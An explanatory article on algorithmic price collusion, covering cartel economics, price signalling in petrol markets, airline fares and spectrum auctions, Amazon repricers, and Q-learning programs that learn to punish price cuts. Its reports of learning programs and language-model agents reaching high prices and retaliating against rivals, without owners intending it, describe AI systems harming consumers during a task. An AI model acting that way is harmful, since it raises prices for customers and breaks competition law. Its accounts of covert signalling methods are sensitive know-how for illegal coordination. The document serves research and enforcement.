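# How AI systems can signal willingness to collude and run a cartel without human communication

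## What must rivals solve to run a cartel, and which parts can software take over?

A cartel is a group of competing firms that keep their prices above the competitive level and share the extra profit. In most cartels, managers have met, telephoned or written to each other to fix a price, then checked that everyone charged it. Many firms now leave pricing to software that reads rivals' prices and changes its owner's price without asking a manager each time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 software helped price roughly a third of 1,600 leading products on Amazon. Algorithmic collusion usually means high prices that such programs reach together although nobody programmed them to and their owners never made an agreement. Competition authorities discussed the subject in June 2017 at a roundtable of the OECD,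 which advises its member governments on economic policy. Later writers still borrow their definitions from the meeting's background paper, *Algorithms and Collusion* (OECD, 2017).

Pricing software comes in three kinds. The simplest follows fixed rules a programmer wrote, such as "match the cheapest rival, but never go below cost plus ten percent". The second, a learning algorithm, finds its rule by trial and error on its own profits. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used the best-studied family, Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table with an estimated long-run profit for every price in every situation and corrects one entry after every period. The third, a language-model agent, is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that works from a goal stated in words. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and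 Who Collects*, instructed such agents to maximise the firm's long-run profit and gave them a table of the last 20 rounds. They replied with a price and two short notes for their own later use. A firm can use such a model at once because its developer has already trained it on a broad range of text, whereas Calvano's learning algorithms typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods before their behaviour settled.

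### The four tasks

Two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each can see the other's prices. Both would earn more if both charged more, but neither wants to be the only expensive one. The OECD lists what firms in this position need: a common policy, a way to monitor who keeps to it, and a way to punish whoever does not. Managers who can talk can agree on a common policy in one conversation. Managers who cannot talk have to solve two separate problems to reach one, so they face four tasks in all. First, one firm has to show that it is willing to collude, and the other has to believe it. Second, the firms have to settle on a price, and on a new one when costs or demand shift. Third, each has to monitor what the others charge. Fourth, they have to punish any deviation, meaning a price cut below the collusive price, hard enough to make cheating unprofitable.

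Economists call collusion explicit when rivals communicate and reach an agreement to restrain competition, and tacit when they sustain high prices only by observing and responding to each other. Competition law forbids agreements rather than high prices, and a firm that sets its own price based on its rival's likely reaction has not made an agreement. Collusion is also hard to prove because nobody can observe the pricing strategy in a manager's head. In *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents*, Harrington argues that this difficulty explains the courts' interest in communication.

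The economic definition of collusion is stricter than everyday usage in one respect. Calvano and colleagues insist that high prices count as collusion only when a scheme of reward and punishment gives each firm a reason to keep its price up. If two firms overcharge because neither has noticed that a price cut would be profitable, they are making a mistake, and the first to notice will lower its price.

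### The standard test market

Most experiments in this field run on one small simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues used for their learning algorithms and later researchers took over for language models. Two firms each sell one product. They set prices at the same moment, period after period, and can see what the other charged before. Each unit costs 1 to make. Customers choose between the two products and buying nothing, according to a formula called logit demand, under which the cheaper product wins more customers but never all of them. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

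$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + 1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices, $a = 2$ is the quality of each product, and $\mu = 0.25$ measures how different the products are in customers' eyes. A smaller $\mu$ means that more customers switch for a small saving. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. Firm 1's profit per period is its margin times its share, $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$.

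Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which no firm gains by changing its own price alone for one period (the one-period Nash equilibrium). The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, put the competitive price at 1.473 and the monopoly price at 1.925. The competitive price is well above the cost of 1 because the products differ and each firm has some customers who prefer its product. At that price, each firm serves 47 percent of customers and earns 0.223 per period. At the monopoly price, the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6 to 27 percent, but each firm earns about 0.337 because its margin nearly doubles.

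The collusion index places an observed profit $\pi$ between these two benchmarks:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N} = \frac{\pi - 0.223}{0.337 - 0.223}$$

Here $\pi^N$ is the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ is the profit at the monopoly price, so a score of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. Two firms earning 0.28 each would score about 0.5.

The index is easy to misread. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price, so two firms charging 1.70, halfway between those prices, score 0.71. Some studies build the index from prices instead, which would give the same firms 0.5. Lee points out that the index can turn negative either because firms are in a price war or because they charge so much that customers leave. Two firms that both charge 2.35 earn no more than two that charge 1.47. A high score can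 have any cause, including the mutual mistake described above. Tran and Yu keep the name "collusion index" but warn that it shows only where an outcome lies relative to the benchmarks, not whether anyone enforces that outcome.

Conditions in this market favor collusion. The firms are identical, costs never change, demand is steady, and each firm sees the other's price perfectly. Bichler and colleagues reason that if collusion did not appear here, it would be even less likely in messier markets, which seems right. They also take its appearance here as a strong indicator that it may occur in more complex settings. That inference is much weaker, because the model leaves out most of what makes real cartels hard to run.

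### What a cheat gains and loses

The temptation to cheat follows directly from the demand formula. These are the profits per period for four pairs of prices:

| Prices | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |
| A rises to 1.925, B stays at 1.473 | 0.118 | 0.368 |

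Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price. A's most profitable one-period deviation is to cut its price to 1.66, which raises its profit from 0.337 to 0.412 and leaves B with less than it would earn under open competition. If the market lasted only one period, both firms would cut their prices and the cartel would fail.

Repetition changes the sum. Suppose B answers any deviation by charging the competitive price for ever after, a strategy known as the grim trigger. The threat is believable, because once each firm expects the competitive price from the other, charging it too is the best either can do. A then gains 0.074 once and loses 0.114 in every later period. Which weighs more depends on the discount factor $\delta$, the value today of one unit of profit that arrives a period from now. Keeping to the monopoly price for ever is worth $\pi^M/(1-\delta)$. Cheating is worth the deviation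 profit $\pi^D$ now plus $\delta\pi^N/(1-\delta)$ later. Keeping to the price is at least as good when

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D - \pi^M}{\pi^D - \pi^N} = \frac{0.4117 - 0.3375}{0.4117 - 0.2230} \approx 0.39$$

Calvano and colleagues put the same threshold at about 40 percent. Cheating becomes attractive only if a firm values next period's profit at well under half of today's, and hardly any business is that impatient over a day or a month. Tran and Yu use a discount factor of 0.95 in their own experiments with learning algorithms. At that level, permanent punishment is far more than is needed to deter cheating, because a single period at the competitive price costs the cheating firm 0.109 in today's terms, more than the 0.074 it gained.

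The threshold rises with the number of firms. Lee runs the same market with four sellers, where the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05, with profits per firm of 0.08 and 0.20 respectively. A firm that cheats now takes customers from three rivals instead of one. It does best by cutting its price to about 1.60, which earns it roughly 0.355 and raises the threshold to 0.56.

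### What fast retaliation changes

Pricing software can shorten the time between a deviation and the answer to it. In an annex to its 2017 paper the OECD works out what that does to the temptation to cheat. Time there runs continuously instead of in periods. Rivals need a time $T$ to notice a price cut and a further time $L$ to respond, and firms discount future profit at a rate $r$. A cheat earns the deviation profit until $T + L$ has passed and the competitive profit, which the annex writes as $\pi^C$, from then on. Adding up the discounted streams gives the condition for collusion to hold:

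$$\pi^M \;\ge\; \pi^D - (\pi^D - \pi^C)\,e^{-r(T+L)}$$

As $T + L$ approaches zero, the exponential term approaches 1 and the right-hand side shrinks to $\pi^C$. The condition becomes $\pi^M \ge \pi^C$, which holds for any cartel worth joining. If rivals match a firm's price cut instantly, the firm never makes sales at the lower price while rivals still charge the higher one, so it gains nothing from cheating, however large $\pi^D$ is.

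Rearranged, the condition requires $e^{-r(T+L)}$ to be at least the ratio from the previous section, which was 0.39 for the two-firm test market. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the injured firm could take over nine years to respond and still deter the cheat, provided the punishment then lasted forever. A cartel of two can therefore work even if its members respond slowly. Speed matters much more when a hundred sellers offer an identical product and the cheapest takes every customer. A seller that undercuts the rest by a cent multiplies its profit by nearly a hundred, so the ratio rises to 0.99 and the others have about five weeks to respond. Tracking 99 competitors and reacting within five weeks is a serious burden for a sales department but trivial for a program. Bichler and colleagues cite a report that the average product price on Amazon changed every ten minutes by 2018.

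This is why the OECD thought that software might spread collusion from markets with few sellers to markets with many. It judged that algorithms clearly favour collusion through two of the market features it reviewed, how well firms can see each other's prices and how often they interact. It expected algorithms to work against collusion through two others, innovation and differences in firms' costs. Better software is itself a field of innovation and can leave firms with unequal costs, and both make a common price harder to hold. The OECD left open whether algorithms' effects on the number of firms and the barriers to entry would help or hinder collusion.

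### Why firms may still fail to collude

The annex concludes that with instant retaliation collusion "can always be sustained". The proof shows that once firms are charging the high price, none of them would want to leave it, but it does not cover how they reached that price.

Competition is also self-sustaining. If every firm charges the competitive price in every period, no firm gains by departing from it, and faster software doesn't change that. Many outcomes between competition and full collusion are stable as well. Bichler and colleagues cite the folk theorem, a result in game theory showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of profits in a repeated game. The theorem doesn't help firms choose among these outcomes. Two stations that would both accept 1.70, 1.80 or 1.925 still have to settle on the same price, and if their costs or products differ, they may prefer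 different ones.

Rivals must also settle who raises its price first. In the last row of the table above, A has raised its price to the monopoly level alone. Its profit drops by almost half, to 0.118, while B earns 0.368 by leaving its price alone, which is more than the 0.337 it would get by joining in. The OECD cites the economist Reinhard Selten on the same problem with many firms, where each would like to stay outside the cartel and sell under its "umbrella", so each waits for the others to start and the cartel may never form. The OECD concedes that perfect visibility and instantaneous retaliation are strong assumptions that real markets may not meet.

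Fast, accurate software helps a lot with two of the four tasks, watching and punishing, but by itself does much less for showing willingness and agreeing on terms. The OECD sorts algorithms into four types by the role they could play in a cartel. Monitoring algorithms collect rivals' prices and punish deviations, but managers still have to set up the cartel by talking to each other. Parallel algorithms keep prices moving together as costs and demand change, for instance because every firm uses the same program or follows one leader, so the members don't have to meet again after each change. Signalling algorithms handle the two harder tasks, announcing a readiness to collude and negotiating the terms through prices or other data that rivals can read. Self-learning algorithms pursue profit while adapting to their rivals, and might arrive at the monopoly price without anyone having designed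 a signal, a rule or a punishment.

On that last possibility, the OECD acknowledged in 2017 that it was "still not clear" how machine learning would reach a collusive outcome. Its list also predates language-model agents, which do not fit neatly into any one of the four roles. A model given a price history and told to maximise long-run profit could monitor rivals, follow a leader, send a signal or punish, without its owner having chosen which.

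## How can a price change tell a rival that a firm is willing to collude?

A firm that cannot talk to its rival can still raise its price and watch how the rival responds. The American judge Richard Posner, quoted by the OECD, compared such a rise to an offer that competitors accept by raising their own prices. Whether this counts as an agreement in law is a separate question. But the firm that raises its price first starts losing customers at once, and its rival earns more for as long as it doesn't follow.

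### What the offer costs

In the two-firm test market, if firm A alone raises its price from the competitive to the monopoly level, its share of customers drops to 13 percent and it loses 0.105 in profit each period until firm B follows. Once B does, A earns 0.114 more per period than under competition, so one period of collusion makes up for roughly one period of waiting.

That makes a short attempt a good bet. Suppose A raises its price for a single period and goes back to 1.473 if B has not followed. Let $q$ be the chance that B follows and both then stay at the monopoly price. The attempt pays when

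$$q\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(\pi^M-\pi^N) \;>\; \pi^N-\pi^L$$

where $\pi^L$ is the 0.118 that a lone leader earns and $\delta$ is again the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.95, success is worth about 2.2 in today's terms and the attempt costs 0.105. A should try if it gives B even a 5 percent chance of following.

B's choice depends on what it expects A to do next. While A holds its price at 1.925, B earns about 0.03 more per period by staying low than by matching. If B believes that A will hold that price whatever happens, it stays low. If B believes that A will give up after one more period, staying low earns the extra 0.03 once and then costs 0.114 in every later period, so B should match. A firm that raises its price first therefore has to convince its rival that it will wait long enough for the rival to match, but will give up if the rival doesn't.

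B can also raise its price part of the way, to 1.66, which is its most profitable short-run reply while A charges the monopoly price. A can't tell from this price alone whether B is making a counter-offer or free riding. If A then lowers its price to match, each firm earns 0.292, still well above the competitive profit.

A bigger obstacle arises before either firm tries to signal, because each may prefer to wait for the other to raise its price first. If A expects B to raise its price next period anyway, A would earn 0.118 and then 0.337 by leading now. By waiting, it would earn 0.223 and then 0.368, because B would be the one losing customers in the second period. A therefore gains about 0.135 by waiting, which is more than it would lose in total from a one-period attempt, and B can make the same calculation. The OECD cites Harrington and Zhao (2012) for the point that such waiting can delay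 or prevent collusion.

The cost of raising its price first makes a firm's signal more credible. Under permanent punishment, only a firm with a discount factor below 0.39 prefers cheating to keeping the monopoly price. Raising the price as bait, waiting for B to follow and then undercutting it costs 0.105 now and brings in 0.189 one period later, so it is worthwhile only for a firm with a discount factor above 0.56. A firm impatient enough to cheat is therefore too impatient to use the bait, and B can take a costly price rise as a sign that A intends to keep the monopoly price. A free signal gives no such assurance, because a firm that plans to cheat can send one too.

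### A leader that paid: petrol in Perth

The best record of a firm making such offers comes from Perth in Western Australia. Since 2001, a state programme called Fuelwatch has required petrol retailers there to file the next day's prices by 2 p.m. and hold them for 24 hours, and the state publishes them all. Retailers set their prices at the same time and can see everything their rivals charge, much as in the test market. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, traced every station's price over 15 years. Prices moved in cycles, jumping by about 11 cents a litre and then falling a little each day until the next jump, which some retailer had to start.

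BP, the largest retailer with about 22 percent of the stations, took on that role. In April 2009 it began raising prices across its whole network on Wednesdays, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August Caltex moved its increase to Fridays, and the other rivals did the same. BP kept raising prices on Wednesdays, so for four months its stations charged 10 to 15 percent more than their rivals for two days of every week. By the reasoning above, this was about as convincing a show of commitment as a firm can give, but the rivals did not return to Thursdays. In December BP switched to Fridays too, and the cycle was unstable until February.

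A much smaller change worked in March 2010. BP skipped its Wednesday price jump for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The next week Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all jumped on Thursday, and they kept to that day. BP returned to leading on Wednesdays with only part of its network. By January 2011 just 12 to 16 of its stations went first, and BP kept changing which ones so that no station became known as expensive.

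BP then tested whether the others still needed a leader. About ten weeks after it first skipped a Wednesday increase, it skipped another and raised prices at 40 stations on Thursday. Caltex raised prices at 33 stations that day, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday, and BP immediately went back to leading. In two later tests, Coles and Woolworths raised prices on Thursday without a leader. After three more tests in 2012, BP stopped leading for good that August. All the large retailers then raised prices on the same day, so none had to bear the cost of signalling first.

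The firms also converged on the size of the daily cuts. BP tried cuts of exactly 2 cents for three months in 2009 and resumed them in March 2010. Within a month, each of the four big retailers was making the same cut at between 55 and 68 percent of its stations. A fixed cut makes prices fall more slowly and makes any larger cut easy to spot.

Average margins rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards, but part of that was a national trend. Relative to other Australian cities, margins rose by 1.00 to 3.49 cents, or 19 to 64 percent, depending on which years and weeks Byrne and de Roos include. They infer BP's purpose from its prices, and they tested whether BP had instead skipped its Wednesday price jumps in response to costs or market shocks. Neither wholesale costs, nor recent trouble coordinating the jumps, nor wider economic shocks predicted the weeks when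 BP skipped them.

### Signals that cost almost nothing

A price rise costs a firm money only if customers see it. The OECD suggested in 2017 that firms might program brief price changes in the middle of the night, which would barely affect sales but could be detected by a rival's software. If those hours account for 1 percent of the day's sales, A's loss falls from 0.105 to about 0.001. Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) argued in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs could signal tacit collusion within seconds.

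The OECD also described a negotiation loop that requires no sales. Each program repeatedly sends proposals, such as offers to raise prices, and reads the others' proposals. Once all of them send the same proposal, they charge that price until a new round of negotiation succeeds. The programs need a rule for choosing the next proposal, because if one keeps proposing 1.80 and the other 1.925, they will never agree. A crude rule would be enough. If every program accepts the lowest price proposed, they settle on 1.80 after one exchange. The OECD presented the night-time changes and the loop as things firms could do, and gave no example of programs doing either on their own.

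People had run a very similar loop decades earlier. US airlines send their fares every day to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, a clearing house that immediately passes them on to travel agents, reservation systems and the other airlines. Each fare carries a first ticket date, the day from which customers can buy it. According to the US Department of Justice, airlines in the early 1990s filed higher fares with first ticket dates several weeks away. Passengers couldn't buy these fares yet, so an airline lost no sales by announcing them. If its rivals filed matching fares, all their prices rose together on the first ticket date. Airlines also used fare codes and footnotes to link one route to another. In a 1994 court statement, reprinted in *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023), the government called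 this an "electronic dialogue" in which the airlines "traded concessions with one another".

The airlines settled, so no court ruled on that account. They agreed to stop announcing most fare increases in advance and to file only fares that customers could buy at the time. In effect, an airline that used a fare increase as a signal again risked losing sales to rivals that kept their fares lower.

Bidders in a US government auction signalled to each other even more cheaply, through the last three digits of their bids. Between August 1996 and January 1997 the Federal Communications Commission sold 1,479 licences for mobile-phone frequencies in rounds, with every bid visible to all. Bidders could name any whole-dollar amount, and bids often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so the last three digits made little difference to the price. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum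 Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) reconstructs a fight over Rochester, Minnesota, which was number 378 on the list of markets. US West and McLeod had been outbidding each other there. In round 59 US West bid \$313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of \$287,000 since round 24. By ending the bid in 378, US West signalled that it was punishing McLeod for competing in Rochester. McLeod paid \$58,000 more to take Waterloo back and bid for Rochester again. US West then bid \$62,378 on another of McLeod's markets, Marshalltown, and raised its own bid for Rochester, which won.

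Only six of the 153 bidders regularly used coded or retaliatory bids, but those six won about 40 percent of the spectrum. On the two blocks of licences open to bidders of any size, they paid \$2.50 per inhabitant covered, against \$4.34 for everyone else. It is less clear that the signals caused the difference, because prices were hardly lower in the markets where someone signalled. Cramton and Schwartz argue that bidders signal where competition is strongest, and that the threat of retaliation can hold prices down even when nobody carries it out. That may be right, but it makes the effect hard to measure. They add that the pattern could be coincidence and that they make no claim about anyone's intent, though two bids in six rounds are unlikely to have both ended in 378 by chance. The FCC later required bidders to choose from nine fixed increments, which made it much harder to put codes in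 bids.

Petrol retailers in Sydney have used actual prices to signal willingness to collude. Since August 2016 a state website, FuelCheck, has shown each station's price in real time. Byrne and colleagues describe "flares", short price jumps at one or two stations shortly before prices rise across the city. On the morning of 4 April 2017 Woolworths raised three stations to 137.9 cents a litre. Caltex raised one to the same price that afternoon, and the next day it put another at 133.9 for three hours. On 6 April BP raised one station to 137.9, and an hour later it raised another 16 to 137.9 and one to 139.9. Within two hours Woolworths and Caltex responded by raising 15 stations between them to 139.9, and hundreds of stations across the city then moved to that price. BP's single station at 139.9 seems to have made the citywide price two cents higher than the 137.9 first signalled.

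Over 17 months, Byrne and colleagues counted 132 such signals before 18 citywide increases. In 59 percent of cases, the retailer later charged the signalled price across its network, exact to the tenth of a cent. Retailers tended to signal from stations with few competitors nearby. One more rival within 500 metres lowered the chance that a station ever signalled by 5.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 28 percent. Retailers also rotated the signalling among stations, and 70 percent of the stations that signalled did so only once.

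Byrne and colleagues classify a price jump as a signal only if it came in the week before a citywide increase, so their data cannot show how often a single station raises its price and no citywide increase follows. Some of the 132 signals they counted may be stations that started the general increase early. The matching prices are harder to explain without signalling, as is a retailer raising the price at one station and lowering it again three hours later. Three of the researchers had also worked for the competition authority in an Australian case over a similar data service in Melbourne, and one had worked for the retailer 7-Eleven.

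A signal that costs nothing to send proves nothing about the sender, but rivals can still act on it when they have past behaviour to judge by. The firms in all three markets did, because they competed repeatedly over many months or rounds. Fast responses also help. Where rivals can answer a price cut within the hour, a firm gains so little by cheating that its good faith hardly matters. The firms then only need to settle which price to charge and when, and a free signal is enough for that.

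### Rivals that follow by rule

In the airline and auction cases, people wrote and read the messages. On Amazon's marketplace, software can both set prices and respond to them, because many sellers use repricing programs. These programs are usually set to undercut the cheapest competitor by a cent or so without going below a chosen floor, so two of them pricing the same product will undercut each other until they reach the floor. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of such sellers, found that firms cut their prices by about 17 percent when they started using a repricing tool and that market prices fell by nearly 10 percent.

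Repricing companies responded by adding a reset. When the price reaches the floor, or at a set hour, the program raises it back to a chosen ceiling. If a rival's program is set to stay a cent below the cheapest competitor, and that competitor resets, the rival's price rises too. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting a reset eventually raised competitors' prices and the market price by 11.4 percent.

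The OECD's night-time scenario proved fairly accurate. Sellers whose prices cycle once a day almost always reset them in the small hours, when few people are shopping, and one repricing company advertised the night reset as a way to push competitors' prices back up.

It is a stretch to call this an offer, though, because the rival's owner may never notice the reset, and the program is just following a rule someone wrote. The leader's main worry, whether the rival would understand and agree, no longer applies, and a price rise can lead the rival's price up without any mutual understanding. The practice was still fairly rare in the data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

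### The choice of program as a signal

A firm that knows its rival runs an undercutting rule can predict how the rival will respond to a price rise. A firm can therefore signal by letting others see which program it uses, and this doesn't always require an announcement. A commentary in The Sling points out that a seller whose price changes every 15 minutes is probably using a repricer, and that such programs can recognise each other's strategies from their price changes.

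Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, worked out when a firm would want its program to resemble its rival's. In their model two firms sell the same good, and for each customer a program predicts whether that person would pay full price or needs a discount. Programs make mistakes. If the two programs make different mistakes, a firm that wrongly asks full price may lose the customer to a rival that offers the discount. If both make the same mistake, the customer has nowhere cheaper to go. Jo and colleagues proved that customers are always worse off when the programs' errors are more alike. For the firms it depends on how closely customers compare prices. Let $\sigma$ be the chance that a customer who could afford full price buys at full price even though the other firm offers the discount. Firms prefer matching errors when

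$$\sigma \;<\; \frac{R\theta-1}{2\theta(R-1)}$$

where $R$ is the profit on a full-price sale divided by the profit on a discounted one, and $\theta$ is the share of customers willing to pay full price. If a full-price sale earns four times as much as a discounted one and half the customers would pay full price, the cut-off is one third. Below it, a firm may pick a less accurate program because it errs in the same places as its rival's.

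That choice resembles the expensive price rise in the test market: the firm gives up some profit, which makes sense only if the rival's program makes the same errors. Jo and colleagues suggest that US courts could treat the choice as a warning sign, and could treat a firm's broadcasting of its choice of model as an invitation to collude. Their analysis does not show that such an invitation works, because it assumes that each firm already knows how accurate the other's program is and how far the two programs agree, which is what a signal would have to convey.

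Firms also have innocent reasons to buy the same program. At the OECD's 2017 roundtable, Ezrachi described a vendor that offers the best pricing software on the market and advertises it so widely that every firm knows of it and would be sensible to buy it. The OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) records that the US Department of Justice's representatives said they would look for documents showing whether a firm knew that its competitors used the same or a similar program. Such knowledge doesn't distinguish coordinated from independent adoption very well if the advertising has reached every firm. Harrington (2024) proposed looking at prices instead. The adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters if firms coordinated their decision to adopt a program, but should not depend on that number if each firm decided independently.

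### When the rival misreads the signal

The main objection to the idea that firms can signal through prices is that price changes are ambiguous. A rise may be an invitation to collude, or it may result from higher costs, low stock or a typing error. A cut may be a punishment, a refusal, a counter-offer or a clearance sale.

Melbourne's big petrol retailers used price changes to negotiate a new pricing pattern, but this took years and led to price wars. Between 2007 and 2013 they could see one another's prices at every station in near real time through Informed Sources, a private data service. Byrne (2026), in *Negotiating Coordination*, describes a five-year transition between pricing patterns that included three turbulent years of bargaining and several price wars. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, which reports a talk by Byrne,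 BP and Coles led the price rises. Woolworths waited some hours each time and gained customers while it was cheaper, which the leaders tolerated in return for its cooperation. Then Woolworths began to wait longer, and in one case the dominant retailer responded by selling below wholesale cost for four weeks. Byrne interprets this as both a punishment and a signal to Woolworths that two extra hours were too many. For about 18 months the day of the price rise shifted from Wednesday round to Monday, and drivers got some very cheap petrol.

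Firms can coordinate price rises faster by talking than by signaling through prices alone. Members of a petrol cartel in Quebec made as many as 65 phone calls in a day to coordinate one price rise, and Australian petrol cartels of the 1990s needed 40 to 45. Melbourne's petrol retailers, using only prices, took five years to coordinate their increases, although the arrangement they worked out could then run without calls, whereas the cartels' calls each day covered a single increase. The ambiguity of price signals makes collusion slow and expensive to set up, but it doesn't prevent it. By the end of the five years, margins in Melbourne had risen by about 30 percent, and retailers there still use the same pricing pattern.

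The firms got around the problem by setting prices in ways that ordinary business doesn't explain. A cost increase affects every station and lasts, so a jump at one station that disappears by evening must have another cause. Two retailers are unlikely to both choose 137.9 on the same day by chance. In Melbourne, the leaders eventually raised prices at a handful of stations first, waited for rivals to match, and then raised the rest over several days, so that each step confirmed the one before.

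In Melbourne, pricing staff made the decisions, not automated systems. Software could be better or worse than people at spotting a price signal. A program can scan hundreds of stations for an unusual price jump in a moment, but only if somebody has written it to look for one or it has learned that such jumps matter. A rule that checks only the cheapest competitor's price and undercuts it would miss a jump at a distant station.

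Limiting the signals firms can send through prices can also reduce misunderstandings. Perth's regulators allowed only one price change a day, hoping to help drivers compare stations. Retailers there could not bargain over delays shorter than a day, and they reached a stable pattern faster than retailers in Melbourne, with far less disruption.

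## How do learning algorithms reach high prices without sending any message?

The petrol managers in Perth and Melbourne meant their rivals to notice a price jump, and the resets on Amazon followed rules that somebody had written. Learning algorithms start with no such intention or rule, yet when two of them compete in the standard test market, their prices usually end up well above the competitive level. Economists have repeated this result many times and mostly accept it, but they disagree about the cause. The algorithms may learn to respond to each other's price cuts in ways that make cutting unprofitable, or they may never learn that a cut would raise their profits.

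### What a Q-learning program does each period

Q-learning is easiest to follow with two prices instead of the fifteen that Calvano and colleagues allowed. In this simplified version, each firm charges either the competitive price of 1.473 ("low") or the monopoly price of 1.925 ("high"). Each firm's program first looks up the state, which is the pair of prices the two firms charged last period. There are four possible states and two prices, so the program's table has eight cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, in today's terms, that the firm will earn from now on if it charges that price in that state and the price with the highest estimate in every later period.

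The program then charges a price, collects its profit, sees what the rival charged, and corrects the one cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the old state, $a$ is the price charged, $\pi$ is the profit just earned and $s'$ is the new state. The bracket is a new estimate of the cell's value, equal to this period's profit plus the discounted value of the price with the highest estimated value in the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the cell moves towards that estimate. At $\alpha = 0.15$, the value in Calvano's main example, the cell moves 15 percent of the way and every other cell stays the same.

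The program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always charged the price that looked best, it would never learn about the others. In Calvano's design, the chance of a random price in period $t$ is $e^{-\beta t}$, with $\beta$ set to 0.000004 in the main example. The program picks at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent of the time after a million.

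This procedure provably finds the best policy for a single program in an unchanging environment if the program explores enough. Two programs learning against each other have no such guarantee, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing.

### How a rule for punishing price cuts can form

Since the state includes the rival's last price, the table can rank the high price first after a period in which both charged it, and the low price first after a period in which the rival cut. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, trained Q-learning programs in a market with only six prices, small enough to read the learned rule off the table. The most successful programs had learned "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy long known from the prisoner's dilemma. In the two-price market it looks like this, with values worked out at a discount factor of 0.95:

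| Prices last period | Price under the rule | Value of following it | Value of the other price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | 6.75 | 6.67 |
| One high, one low | Low | 6.64 | 6.42 |
| Both low | High | 6.75 | 6.67 |

If one firm cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the one after. In every row of the table, following this rule is worth more than departing from it, so neither program changes its behavior. The punishment consists only of which cells hold the highest numbers.

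Suppose firm B's table already contains this rule, and firm A's cell for cutting when both prices are high is 6.80. This is above 6.75, so A cuts. It earns 0.368, lands in the middle row, and computes a fresh estimate of $0.368 + 0.95 \times 6.64 \approx 6.67$. The cell falls to 6.78. After four such cuts it is below 6.75, and A stops cutting. If B had ignored the cuts and stayed high, A's fresh estimate would have been at least 6.78, and A would have kept cutting.

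The example assumes that B already has the rule, but no program starts with one. While both programs still price mostly at random, neither responds to the other, so a scheme of reward and punishment can form only as exploration fades. Calvano and colleagues suggest why the schemes that last are forgiving. They never observed the grim trigger, and they reason that a random price cut would sooner or later set it off and trap both programs at low prices until another accident freed them. Schemes that recover from such accidents would therefore last longer. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has proved it for programs of this kind.

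### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues used the full grid of fifteen prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, which gives 225 states and 3,375 cells. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed and ran 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. The average collusion index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, depending on the combination.

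In the main example it averaged 0.85. Only a little over a quarter of the pairs of programs settled on a constant price that both charged. The rest charged different prices or cycled through several. In about half of the sessions, each program's prices were the best possible reply to the other's learned rule.

To find out what held prices up, the researchers overrode one program for a single period and made it undercut its rival. The rival lowered its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the undercutting program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. After small forced cuts, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would not happen if prices were merely drifting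 back to a resting point. A later audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), disputes that the rival's response works as a deterrent.

In control runs where the programs couldn't remember past prices, they couldn't punish, and profits rose only slightly above the competitive level. Punishment also doesn't deter programs that ignore the future. With the discount factor cut to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and rounding to the nearest permitted price could account for 0.12 of that.

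Collusion weakened with more firms but did not disappear. The index fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Part of the drop occurred because the table grew to about 50,000 cells with three firms and over 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stayed the same. When the researchers let three firms explore more, the index rose to nearly 0.75. Unequal costs and random swings in demand reduced collusion modestly. A rival that entered and left the market at random reduced it more. The index dropped below 0.60, and price cuts were profitable in a sizable share of cases.

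In Timo Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), two Q-learning firms take turns setting prices. Each price stays fixed for two periods, and the other firm sees it before choosing its own. The firms also reached high prices and learned to punish cuts, though the result depended on how finely the price list was divided. Because one firm always moves first, the design comes closer to the price leadership of the petrol markets. Calvano and colleagues object that software can change a price at any moment, and that fixing prices for two periods may itself help firms coordinate.

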